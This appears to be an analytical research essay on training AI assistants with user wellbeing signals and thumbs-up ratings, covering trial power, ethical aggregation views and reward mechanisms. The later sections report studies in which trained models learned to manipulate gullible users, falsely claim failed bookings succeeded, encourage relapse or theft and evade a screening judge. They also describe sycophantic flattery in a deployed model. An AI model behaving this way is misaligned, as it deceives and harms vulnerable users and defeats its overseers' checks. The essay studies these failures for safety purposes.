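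*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, compared personalised with ordinary relationship advice among 992 people. In an earlier pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so the researchers instructed it not to do this before they started the main trial. They chose the trial's size to detect average differences of 0.3 standard deviations, and a harm to one person in 1,000 would shift the average by far less.

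In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each participant a version and either emotional or political topics. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to the warmer versions than the colder ones, so a wellbeing reward based on their mood at that moment would have favoured warmth. After four weeks, the average difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. If one participant in 1,000 had got worse by five standard deviations, the average would have moved by only 0.005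 standard deviations.

The team also classified people by how their feelings about the chatbot changed. In 23.0% of participants, sadness at the end of conversations grew while liking for the chatbot fell, which Kirk and colleagues interpret as a sign of developing dependency. Random fluctuations would put some people in this category anyway, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version rather than a cold one, one more showed the pattern. When warm versions were combined with emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. These are net figures, so the warm versions may have produced the pattern in a larger number of people while preventing it in others. The pattern is far milder than tail harm, but the team would have missed it if they had compared only average health scores. They studied the general population, and they say vulnerable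 users may be at risk of more serious harm.

Some purpose-built chatbots seem to help. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a lasting reduction in distress after a single session with a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs. Its comparison group only filled in questionnaires, so part of the benefit could come from having any conversation. Luettgau and colleagues used their hobby group to control for this, and found no lasting advantage for advice. The breakup trial aimed to recruit 220 people, enough to detect a modest average benefit but far too few to detect rare harm. Its one-month questionnaire went only to people who had completed the survey on the first day, so anyone who quit because the session upset them would not have received it.

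*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomized trial of another such product, the Flourish app, at three US institutions. Its AI wellbeing coach encourages students to act on their problems and connect with other people instead of only talking to the AI. Even a clear average benefit from such an app would not show whether it severely harms a few users, since ruling out harm to one student in 10,000 would take about 30,000 students using it.

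The following table applies the 3/*n* rule to the trials with known participant numbers or recruitment targets. It generously assumes that no one dropped out and that the researchers would have noticed every severe harm.

| Trial | Chatbot users | Length of use | Highest rate of severe harm compatible with seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Four weeks | 1 in 330 |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One conversation | 1 in 770 |
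| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Four weeks | 1 in 680 |
| *Tailored to you* | 992 | Five days | 1 in 330 |
| *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* | About 110 (half the target) | One conversation | 1 in 37 |

These trials are small for studying users with rare conditions. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If participants resembled those users, a trial would need about 4,300 of them for a 95% chance of including even one person with such signs.

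### Heavy use and worse outcomes

In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. The researchers did not assign the number of minutes at random, so heavy use may not have caused these outcomes. Someone who loses their job in the second week has more free time, more worries and fewer colleagues to talk to. They may well chat more and feel lonelier, and adjusting for their initial loneliness would not account for that. Loneliness can also lead people to chatbots, and some heavy users might have been lonelier still without one.

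Comparing only voice and text users with equal use also undoes some of the randomization, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. People assigned the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. A text user who chats for ten minutes a day may therefore be a different sort of person from a voice user who does the same.

A longer study has the same difficulty and lost more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. Following people over time helps show which change came first, but a third factor could still cause both. Only 439 people, or 37.1%, answered the second survey. The researchers used a statistical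 correction for this, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people leave, and those who fared worst may be among the 743 who did not reply.

A correlation is enough reason to check on heavy users, but changing how the assistant treats them requires knowing the cause. Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might become more emotionally distant as a person's use grows, while encouraging them to see other people. This could help if long conversations cause loneliness, but if lonely people talk more, it could take support away from those who have least. Their own results give some reason for caution, because at high levels of use the neutral voice was associated with less socializing and more problematic use than text. Randomly assigning some people a daily time limit would test more directly whether heavy use is the cause.

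## Whether gains to many can justify severe harm to a few

Even if researchers settled these causal questions and knew exactly whom each version of an assistant helps and harms, a developer would still have to decide how many small gains, if any, make up for one grave loss. Philosophers and economists have debated this for decades, mostly in the context of public policy and medical care, and their main answers correspond to different training objectives.

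A single case shows where the answers differ. A developer with a million users, 1,000 of them vulnerable, can release either a warm assistant or a careful one. Wellbeing runs from 0 to 100, and a point is as large a benefit to someone at 10 as to someone at 70. After a year, users would be at these levels:

| | 999,000 other users | 1,000 vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|
| Warm assistant | 70.1 | 10 |
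| Careful assistant | 70.0 | 50 |

For every vulnerable user who ends up 40 points lower with the warm assistant, 999 other people end up 0.1 points higher.

### Four ways to weigh the same harm

A utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing and picks the assistant with the larger total or, since the number of users is fixed, the larger average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

The warm assistant has the higher average, 70.04 to 69.98. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) defends judging by the average. He imagines someone who must choose between two social systems without knowing whose place they will take. If they have an equal chance, 1/*n*, of being any of the *n* members and they maximize their expected utility, they will choose the system with the higher average. The average gives a vulnerable person's interests the same weight as anyone else's.

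Harsanyi infers how much people value things from the risks they would take to get them, and a utilitarian can use this method to dispute the result above. If people would refuse a 1-in-1,000 chance of a psychotic episode in return for slightly more pleasant chats, they must rate the episode as at least 999 times as bad as the chats are good. The episode should then count as a loss of at least 99.9 points, not 40, and the warm assistant would no longer score higher.

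Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, describes a different view, now usually called prioritarianism, on which benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Economists often write it as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(w_i)$$

where *g* is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly, so a point adds more at 10 than at 70. What matters is how badly off people are, not how they compare with others. Parfit gives the analogy of people at high altitude, who struggle to breathe whether or not anyone lives below them. A prioritarian therefore sees nothing good in making an assistant worse for most users merely to bring them closer to the vulnerable ones.

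Parfit leaves the amount of extra weight to judgement, and here that amount determines which assistant ranks higher. If *g* is the square root, the 999 small gains total 5.97 and the one vulnerable user's loss is 3.91, so the warm assistant ranks higher. If *g* is the natural logarithm, the gains total 1.43 and the loss is 1.61, so the careful assistant ranks higher.

The maximin rule makes the worst-off person as well off as possible by maximizing the smallest *w*ᵢ. The careful assistant wins by 50 to 10, however many other users there are. Group DRO, which trains for the group with the highest loss, applies the same idea to groups. The philosopher John Rawls proposed the rule for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to a product stretches his theory. Like Harsanyi, he imagines people choosing principles without knowing their own position, but he thinks they would protect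 the worst position. One of his reasons, which *The Strains of Commitment* discusses, is that people cannot agree in good faith to a principle that may impose intolerable burdens on some of them. This reason does not require them to be pessimistic about their own chances. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also says that maximin as a standard of fairness is quite different from maximin as a rule for making decisions under uncertainty.

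Limited aggregation allows a developer to add up benefits only when each is large enough to compare with the harm. The best-known example comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks, and his rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do so, however many people are watching.

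Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, defends a principle for such cases that he had introduced in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right option satisfies the largest total of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength:

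$$\max_{a}\sum_{i\in R(a)} s_i$$

Here *R*(*a*) is the set of people with relevant claims to option *a*, and *s*ᵢ is the strength of each claim. Voorhoeve tests relevance by asking whether a person could permissibly put their own claim first when it competes with one other person's. Someone may use their own resources to avoid becoming paraplegic instead of saving a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

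By this test, a tenth of a point is irrelevant next to a loss of 40 points, so the careful assistant is better. But suppose the careful assistant left the other users at 55 instead of 70, and those 15 points were the difference between depression and recovery. Those users' claims would then plausibly be relevant, and there are so many of them that the warm assistant would be better by this test, though the careful assistant would still be better by maximin.

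| View | Gains of 0.1 that balance one loss of 40 | Choice if the others gain 0.1 each | Choice if the others gain 15 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 400 | Warm | Warm |
| Prioritarian, square root | About 650 | Warm | Warm |
| Prioritarian, logarithm | About 1,130 | Careful | Warm |
| Maximin | No number | Careful | Careful |
| Limited aggregation | No number | Careful | Warm, if 15 points is relevant |

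Many people seem to share the judgements behind limited aggregation. Voorhoeve reports an online survey in which 64% of 532 people thought that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving a young adult's life, but that preventing mild headaches never could. Only 4% accepted both trades, as utilitarians and prioritarians do, while 31% rejected both, in line with maximin. The respondents were mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve doubts that they are typical even of philosophers. He also cites the public outrage in Oregon in 1990 when officials setting priorities for Medicaid, which pays for poor people's health care, ranked tooth capping above treatment for deadly appendicitis because it was more cost-effective. A utilitarian can reply that these intuitions are unreliable because people are bad at imagining very large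 numbers.

### The argument against averaging

These judgements suggest an argument against training an assistant on its users' average wellbeing:

1. Training for the average can produce an assistant that gravely harms a few people and slightly benefits many others, when a different assistant would have spared the few.
2. A developer should judge an assistant by what happens to each person, not by the prospects people had before anyone knew who would be harmed.
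3. Slight benefits to many people cannot outweigh a grave harm to one, however many people benefit.
4. A developer should therefore not train for the average when it would have this result.

The description of the trade-off may be wrong, because the people an assistant can harm most may also be the ones it can help most. Suppose the million users include 3,000 isolated people who would be at 60 with the warm assistant but only at 40 with the careful one. Their 20-point gains are not trivial and probably count under Voorhoeve's principle. Whether they outweigh 1,000 losses of 40 depends on how much a person's low starting point strengthens their claim. This is a serious objection to making an assistant colder for everyone, and Fang and colleagues' results for the neutral voice at high levels of use give it some support. The objection is weaker as a defence of averaging, because a developer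 may be able to keep the support for isolated users while removing the replies that harm people with delusions.

Judging by outcomes instead of prospects is more controversial. If nobody can tell who is vulnerable, each user of the warm assistant has a 999-in-1,000 chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 40. Each user's expected gain is therefore about 0.06 points, and it seems odd to protect people from a gamble that is good for each of them.

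Supporters of the other three views can also use this argument. If a developer compares expected wellbeing, each of the million users is at 70.04 with the warm assistant and 69.98 with the careful one. The warm assistant is then better on prioritarianism, whatever the function *g*, and on maximin. It is also better on limited aggregation, because nobody has a claim to the careful one. In this example, the choice between comparing prospects and comparing outcomes matters more than the choice among the four views. Prioritarians disagree about which to compare, and *Another defence of the priority view* (Parfit, 2012) discusses how much weight they should give to actual and to expected benefits.

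Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue for judging choices by their outcomes in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2013). On their view, the developer here already knows that 1,000 people will end up at 10 and is missing only their names. If it would choose the careful assistant after learning the names, whoever they turned out to be, it should choose that assistant now.

Users' risks are also unequal in practice. Suppose the 1,000 people who would be harmed all belong to a recognizable group of 10,000, such as people with a history of mania. Each member then has a 10% chance of losing 40 points and an expected loss of 3.9 points, so not everyone gains in prospect. Harsanyi could answer that people's real risks need not be equal, because the equal chances in his thought experiment can express the moral principle that everyone's interests have the same weight. That is a reasonable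 case for impartiality, but it no longer depends on what these users would accept for themselves.

People's everyday behaviour seems to contradict the claim that slight benefits can never outweigh a grave harm. Harsanyi describes someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to an excellent one in Chicago. The maximin rule, which judges each option by its worst outcome, tells them to stay because the flight could kill them. For the same reason, they could never cross a street. Harsanyi was criticising maximin, but the problem also affects limited aggregation. If a million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death to save five minutes, about one of them will die, and nobody gains more than five minutes. Someone who says that no number of small conveniences can outweigh a death seems committed to forbidding them from taking that risk.

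Voorhoeve sets this problem aside by considering only choices whose effects are certain. A defender could say that travellers choose the risk, that each gets the convenience in return, and that each person's risk is tiny. Users of the warm assistant have not knowingly accepted any risk, and a few of them bear nearly all of it. So the objection does not justify the warm assistant, but it does rule out a policy of preventing every severe harm no matter how much other users lose. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users will probably contribute to some deaths however carefully its developer trains it.

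Several critics also object that, under limited aggregation, an option nobody will take can reverse the choice between two others. Suppose that losing a finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. A health official who can prevent either a thousand cases of paraplegia or a billion lost fingers may then have to save the fingers. If saving one person's life is a third option, the fingers stop counting, and preventing the paraplegia takes priority over both alternatives. Voorhoeve accepts this and compares it to a promise. If you have promised a friend your spare room, you may not keep it empty for your own comfort, but you may give it to an asylum seeker instead. The comparison makes the principle less strange, but the principle would still be awkward to train on, because an assistant's score would depend on which other versions the developer had considered.

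Someone who accepts the premises might still worry about what would replace the average. Harsanyi imagines a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Maximin favors treating the cancer patient, because it puts the worst-off person's smallest interest above everyone else's largest. It would likewise favor a change that gave a tenth of a point to one user at 5 and took 20 points from each of a million people at 70. This seems a decisive objection to maximin applied to individual users, but it does not justify averaging, because prioritarians and supporters of limited aggregation consider both how much each person would gain and how badly off they are.

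### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

None of the four calculations accounts for how people reached their final levels. If the vulnerable users would have been at 50 without an assistant, the warm assistant causes their loss. If they were falling ill and would have been at 10 anyway, the warm assistant fails to help them, whereas the careful one rescues them. The final levels are the same in both cases, but many people think it is harder to justify harming someone than failing to save them.

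Harsanyi's cases against maximin mostly concern withholding help, such as medicine or education, and Voorhoeve limits his argument to naturally occurring harms. These examples don't fully fit an assistant that persuades a man his mother is plotting against him, because the assistant helps cause the harm. But if trivial benefits cannot justify leaving someone to a natural harm, they presumably cannot justify inflicting a similar harm either.

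The distinction also matters if an assistant prevents some suicide attempts and causes an equal number of others. A utilitarian who regarded all these attempts as equally bad would call the result neutral, but someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it would not.

In conversation, it can be hard to distinguish causing harm from failing to prevent it. A chatbot that agrees with an existing delusion may add to a harm that was already under way. An assistant that has encouraged someone to confide in it for months, then ends the chat when they mention suicide, is not simply a bystander. A developer could try to build the distinction into a wellbeing reward by comparing how each user fares with how they would have fared without the assistant, and weighting losses more heavily than gains. But nobody can observe how an individual user would have fared without it.

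### How the FDA weighed a rare side effect

Medicines regulators regularly approve drugs that severely harm a few patients. In November 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, for relapsing multiple sclerosis, a disease that can cause lasting disability. Over two years the drug cut relapses by about two-thirds compared with a placebo. The manufacturers suspended sales in February 2005 after trial participants developed PML, a brain infection that often kills or disables. Researchers who reviewed about 3,000 participants found three cases, two of them fatal, or roughly one per 1,000 people over an average of 18 months.

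The FDA allowed the drug back in June 2006, generally for patients whom other treatments had not helped or who could not tolerate them. Doctors, infusion centres and patients all had to register, and patients had to learn about the risk and have regular checks. In 2012 the FDA also recognized a blood test for antibodies to the virus that causes PML. Patients who test negative have a much lower risk of PML.

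This was about the same rate of severe harm as in the warm assistant's case, but the FDA's decision is much easier to defend. Fewer relapses of a disabling disease are a serious benefit, so patients' claims to the drug would count under limited aggregation, and the people who ran the risk were the ones who stood to gain. The FDA would be very unlikely to accept the same risk for a headache pill. It also limited natalizumab to patients for whom the likely benefit justified the danger, rather than averaging the benefit over everyone who might take it.

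No prescriber checks who should use a general-purpose assistant, and a person in a manic episode may be unable to weigh a warning. The comparison therefore gives some support to an assistant that carries a small risk but greatly helps people who understand that risk, and almost none to a slightly warmer tone for everyone.

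## Why ratings from users in crisis can reward harmful replies

Developers seldom choose outright between a warm assistant and a careful one. Training settles most such questions through many small adjustments towards whatever scores higher, and if the score comes from users, it depends on the state those users are in. That can lead to harm in three steps:

1. A person's state changes which replies they reward. Someone who is manic, or who badly wants a drink, may give a thumbs-up to encouragement that would have alarmed them a month earlier.
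2. The state leaves traces in what the person writes, or in notes the assistant keeps from earlier chats.
3. Training makes highly rated replies more likely in conversations that resemble the ones where they earned those ratings, so harmful replies become more common where the traces appear.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this process in 2024. They call users "gameable" if a chatbot can get positive feedback from them through harmful means. A user can be gameable without being especially vulnerable, such as a contented traveller who thanks a chatbot for a booking it never made. Some vulnerable users also aren't gameable, such as a suicidal person who gives a thumbs-up to an honest reply.

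Whether a harmful reply pays off in ratings depends on how likely the user is to be gameable, given everything in the conversation. Call that probability *q*. Suppose the harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by *g* and lowers anyone else's by *l*. It raises the expected rating if

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,l, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

If *g* and *l* are equal, the threshold is 50%. When only 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone a harmful reply would lower the average rating. But suppose a certain phrase appears in 90% of gameable users' messages and 1% of other people's. About 65% of the users who write it are then gameable, so the harmful reply gets a higher average rating from this group than the honest one. Only about 0.2% of the remaining users are gameable, so training favours the honest reply for them. If the phrase appeared in 10% of other people's messages, only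 16% of the users who wrote it would be gameable, and training would favour the honest reply for everyone.

Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge a reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. When users rate replies with a thumbs up or down, the model already has information about the rater from their messages.

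### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. They trained it in four situations:

- In "therapy-talk", a user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or violent urges.
- In "booking-assistance", a user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the error.
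- In "action-advice", a user is wondering whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- In "political-questions", a user asks about a political topic in a way that reveals their own opinion.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. A language model playing the user rated each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They trained on these examples with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples rather than pairs of replies to the same prompt. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle continued until ratings stopped rising.

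At first every simulated user was gameable. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks of harmful actions and agreed with political views, however extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work. The assistant called the plan clever and advised her on how to hide the theft.

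Users in therapy-like conversations are unlikely to all reward harmful replies, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with mixed populations. Notes at the start of each conversation implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while answering the rest appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

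One reason may be that the method learns only from extreme ratings. Only about 6% of conversations count as positive examples, so if the gameable users gave the highest scores in a batch, their 2% of conversations could supply almost a third of those examples. Real users also rarely leave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and people with strong reactions may be the most likely to leave one.

### Cues the model can use

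Telling the model that a user is gullible comes close to giving it the answer. Williams and colleagues therefore varied the cues, with half of the users gameable in each case:

| How gameable users differed from others | Result |
|---|---|
| Clearly, in the opening message, with no notes | The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with notes about gullibility |
| Subtly, in the opening message, with no notes | It struggled to tell users apart after one turn, but not after two |
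| Not at all in the opening message, only in later turns | 75% of gameable users' conversations were harmful, and 20% of other users' |
| By favourite colour in the notes, red or blue | It learned to target users who liked red, again faster than with notes about gullibility |

The colour result suggests that the model could learn from any trait that correlated with favourable ratings, without understanding vulnerability. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" slowed learning because it made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

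Targeting was also imperfect in the conversations with identical openings, where one in five non-gameable users received harmful replies. If those error rates held in a population with 2% gameable users, 13 non-gameable users would get a harmful conversation for every gameable user who did. The rates probably would not hold, because so many annoyed users would lower the average rating. Williams and colleagues also expect the error rates to change with the make-up of the population.

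### Benchmarks and attempted fixes

The team ran three standard benchmarks on the trained models. The first tests whether a user's stated opinion sways the model's answers to 1,070 quiz questions. The second tests whether the model's feedback on an argument, a poem or a piece of mathematics is more positive when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third measures how often the model completes a sentence in a toxic way. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. None of these benchmarks includes the kind of user the model had learned to treat differently, so a developer relying on them would have found nothing wrong.

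Mixing ordinary safety data into the training hardly helped, even when it made up 75% of the examples. It improved the benchmark scores, though, which made a harmful model look safer than it was. A plausible explanation is that the safety data taught good behaviour in conversations without the cues, where the model was already behaving well.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. They tried screening with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none was reliable.

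The judge failed in two ways. In the therapy conversations, it caught most of the overt encouragement, but the model still learned to give such encouragement from the borderline examples that got through. In the booking conversations, the judge could see all the failed tool calls and had explicit instructions to treat hiding them as deception. It stopped the model from learning to lie about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

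Asking the model to explain itself would not have helped much either. The team gave a version trained with 10% gameable users a private space to reason before answering. When a man had been off methamphetamine for three days, the model reasoned that he needed a small dose to keep his job, and that it should validate his beliefs so that he would keep coming back. It then recommended the dose. When the team changed only his character traits to those of a non-gameable user, the model urged him not to relapse. Its reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The training had not rewarded any written reasoning, so these justifications developed as a side effect, and they may not reflect what produced the replies. Even so, they could mislead anyone who checks a wellbeing reward by reading the model's stated motives.

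### How far the experiment carries over

The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful replies, and they chose the 2% figure rather than measuring it. The experiment therefore shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how many real people would give them. Parts of the set-up were also artificial. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took harmful advice had a good time and rated later replies more highly.

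The conversations lasted only one or two turns. The team tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce more harm than the short version. The results therefore provide little evidence about delusions that build up over months. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those too are small and old by 2026 standards, and current training combines many more rewards.

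No one seems to have published a replication with real users, and an ethics board seems unlikely to approve one. The closest evidence Williams and colleagues cite is a 2024 study by Wen and others, in which RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. Williams and colleagues also point out that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging dangerous acts come from companion apps whose makers are known to train on user feedback. That fits their account, but companion apps also attract lonely users and allow intense relationships, either of which could explain the cases.

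### Replies that vary with the user's state

Deployed chatbots answer differently depending on how the user is doing. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and the companion app Replika, and estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of response to each type of message. When people were distressed, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika tended to ask questions and express care.

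The GPT-4.1 conversations came from 110 people who talked to the model weekly for four weeks, with memory carried over between sessions. As the weeks passed, the model asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within rather than from an outside event, the model also pushed back less, and it set limits or referred people elsewhere more often. In an exploratory comparison, it asked fewer questions of people who scored high for depression, anxiety and loneliness.

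These findings support the second step of the mechanism, that a model detects a person's state, but not the third. Chu and colleagues say their method cannot show what the developers rewarded in training. The change over four weeks could come from the stored memories or from what people chose to write. Fewer questions do not necessarily mean worse care, since a referral may be the best response to someone in serious distress.

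### Approval for distorting conversations

The best field evidence on ratings comes from Anthropic, where Sharma and colleagues classified 563,612 Claude conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of these conversations a thumbs-up. The thumbs-up rate was higher both for conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential and for those in which users handed over their moral judgments or important decisions.

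The researchers looked separately at conversations in which a distortion seemed to have taken effect. Approval was still above the baseline when users had adopted a false belief, but well below it when they had acted on Claude's guidance against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted to a former partner. This difference may arise partly because people give harmful replies low ratings once they recognise the harm, and someone who has come to believe something false doesn't recognise it. The low approval is also partly built into the definition, because the classifier generally counted an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret and linked it to the AI, and people who regret following advice will rate it badly. The figures also leave out people who acted on similar advice but didn't regret it or didn't say so.

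The rated sample changed a good deal over the period, which also weakens the first result. Software's share shrank, while personal subjects and signs of vulnerability became more common. Distortion potential rose most sharply after May 2025, and it also rose within subject areas. The overall approval rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, perhaps because better models made fewer simple errors for people to complain about.

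Sharma and colleagues compared each type of conversation with a single baseline for the whole period. If all the conversations with distortion potential had taken place between June and October 2025, their approval rate would have been about 82.9%, three points above the baseline, even with users indifferent to distortion. The real conversations were more spread out, so timing would account for a smaller gap. The researchers checked that the pattern held across subject areas, but a comparison within each month would be more convincing.

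The same caution applies to their finding that mental health conversations made up a larger share of conversations in months when more of them had distortion potential (a correlation of 0.92). Both measures rose over the same 14 months, and any two rising series will correlate.

The approval figures do not show what the same users would have thought of a different reply, and they do not separate users in crisis from everyone else. They therefore support the first step of the mechanism more strongly for people in general than for those most at risk.

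### What a preference model rewards

Anthropic's team also tested whether a preference model would pass this bias on to an assistant. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which a bad reply could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, and kept the 360 most likely to lead to such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then used best-of-*N* sampling, which keeps whichever of *N* replies the preference model scores highest. Using a larger *N* simulates stronger training pressure.

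The preference model was a standard one, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The share of distorting replies did not change substantially as *N* grew. The model sometimes ranked a distorting reply above a better one, but unlike the raw thumbs ratings, it did not consistently favour distorting replies. This fits the argument that annotators are harder to game than users, although the two tests used very different conversations. It also means that this preference model would have done little to correct an assistant that already gave distorting replies.

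Many of the replies that counted as distorting were far milder than tail harm. In one example, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by one o'clock asks Claude to just decide what they should do first. The preference model gave 0.84 to a reply telling them to stop work and eat, and −0.14 to one that gave much the same advice but handed the decision back to the user. Most people would probably prefer the first reply too. The grader also sometimes gave different verdicts on replies that hardly differed. A test restricted to delusions and suicidal crises might give better or worse results than this one.

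### Experiments on agreement

Experiments avoid the problem of a changing sample. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran several for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026). People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its replies more highly and were more inclined to use it again. Ifländer and colleagues cite the study as evidence of harm to third parties, since the other person in the conflict never used the chatbot and could not rate it.

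The participants were not in crisis, so their preference for agreement seems ordinary, and a crisis might strengthen it. Agreement can also mislead people who reason well. In a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues (2026), even an ideal Bayesian, someone who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, can spiral into a false belief while talking to a sycophantic chatbot.

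A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a user gives a strange idea a 1% chance of being true, and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Each agreement then doubles the odds. After seven, the user should consider the idea 56% likely, and after ten, 91%. The user is updating correctly from a false assumption, because a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true.

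An assistant's early replies can help make a user gameable, which complicates the first step of the mechanism. A user who might have welcomed a challenge in the first message could resent it after the assistant has agreed with them ten times.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. The update also changed how the model used memory and brought in newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

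OpenAI's account does not give the weights, but an example shows how this could work. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point lower than an honest one on the main reward and two points higher on the predicted thumbs rating. If the thumbs rating has a weight of 0.4, the honest reply wins by 0.2 points. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points, so training can start to favour flattery without anyone deciding to reward it.

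The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour before launch, and people seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone. No test required for launch measured sycophancy, though the company had discussed the risk for some time. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users and questions on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

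The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about a day later. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good.

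This is the clearest public case of user ratings contributing to harmful behaviour in a major assistant, although OpenAI changed several things at once and doesn't claim that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone were responsible. It is weaker evidence that training on ratings can lead an assistant to target vulnerable users, because the flattery was widespread. That is probably why the company noticed it within days. If the update had flattered only people with signs of mania, most users would have had nothing to complain about, and the A/B results might have looked just as good.

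### People in distress who reward honest help

Many people in distress surely reward honest help. Someone who asks whether one more drink would matter may be hoping to hear that it would. Williams and colleagues expect a significant fraction of real users in therapy-like conversations to prefer a hard truth to encouragement they know is bad for them. If such people are the majority, training on their ratings could make an assistant honest with everyone in a similar state.

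Whether training rewards a harmful reply depends on who leaves a rating and on whether the model can tell users apart. If the reply gains as much reward from each gameable user as it loses from each user who prefers honesty, it is rewarded on average only when more than half of the people in similar conversations are gameable. If those who prefer honesty are half as likely to leave a rating, the threshold drops to a third. Even a large majority who prefer honesty doesn't protect a minority who write in a recognisably different way, because the model can learn to reply to that minority differently. A developer therefore needs to know the share of gameable people within each recognisable group, such as users who describe a secret mission and no longer sleep. The share in that group could be very high even if the share among distressed users as a whole was low.

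No published study seems to have measured how users in crisis rate harmful replies. A study could show consenting users two replies that clinicians consider safe, one more validating and the other more challenging, and ask which they prefer. About 385 people in each group would be enough to estimate the share preferring validation to within five percentage points. Asking them again some weeks later would show how many had changed their minds. Because both replies would have to be safe, the study would give only indirect evidence of how people would rate a dangerous one.

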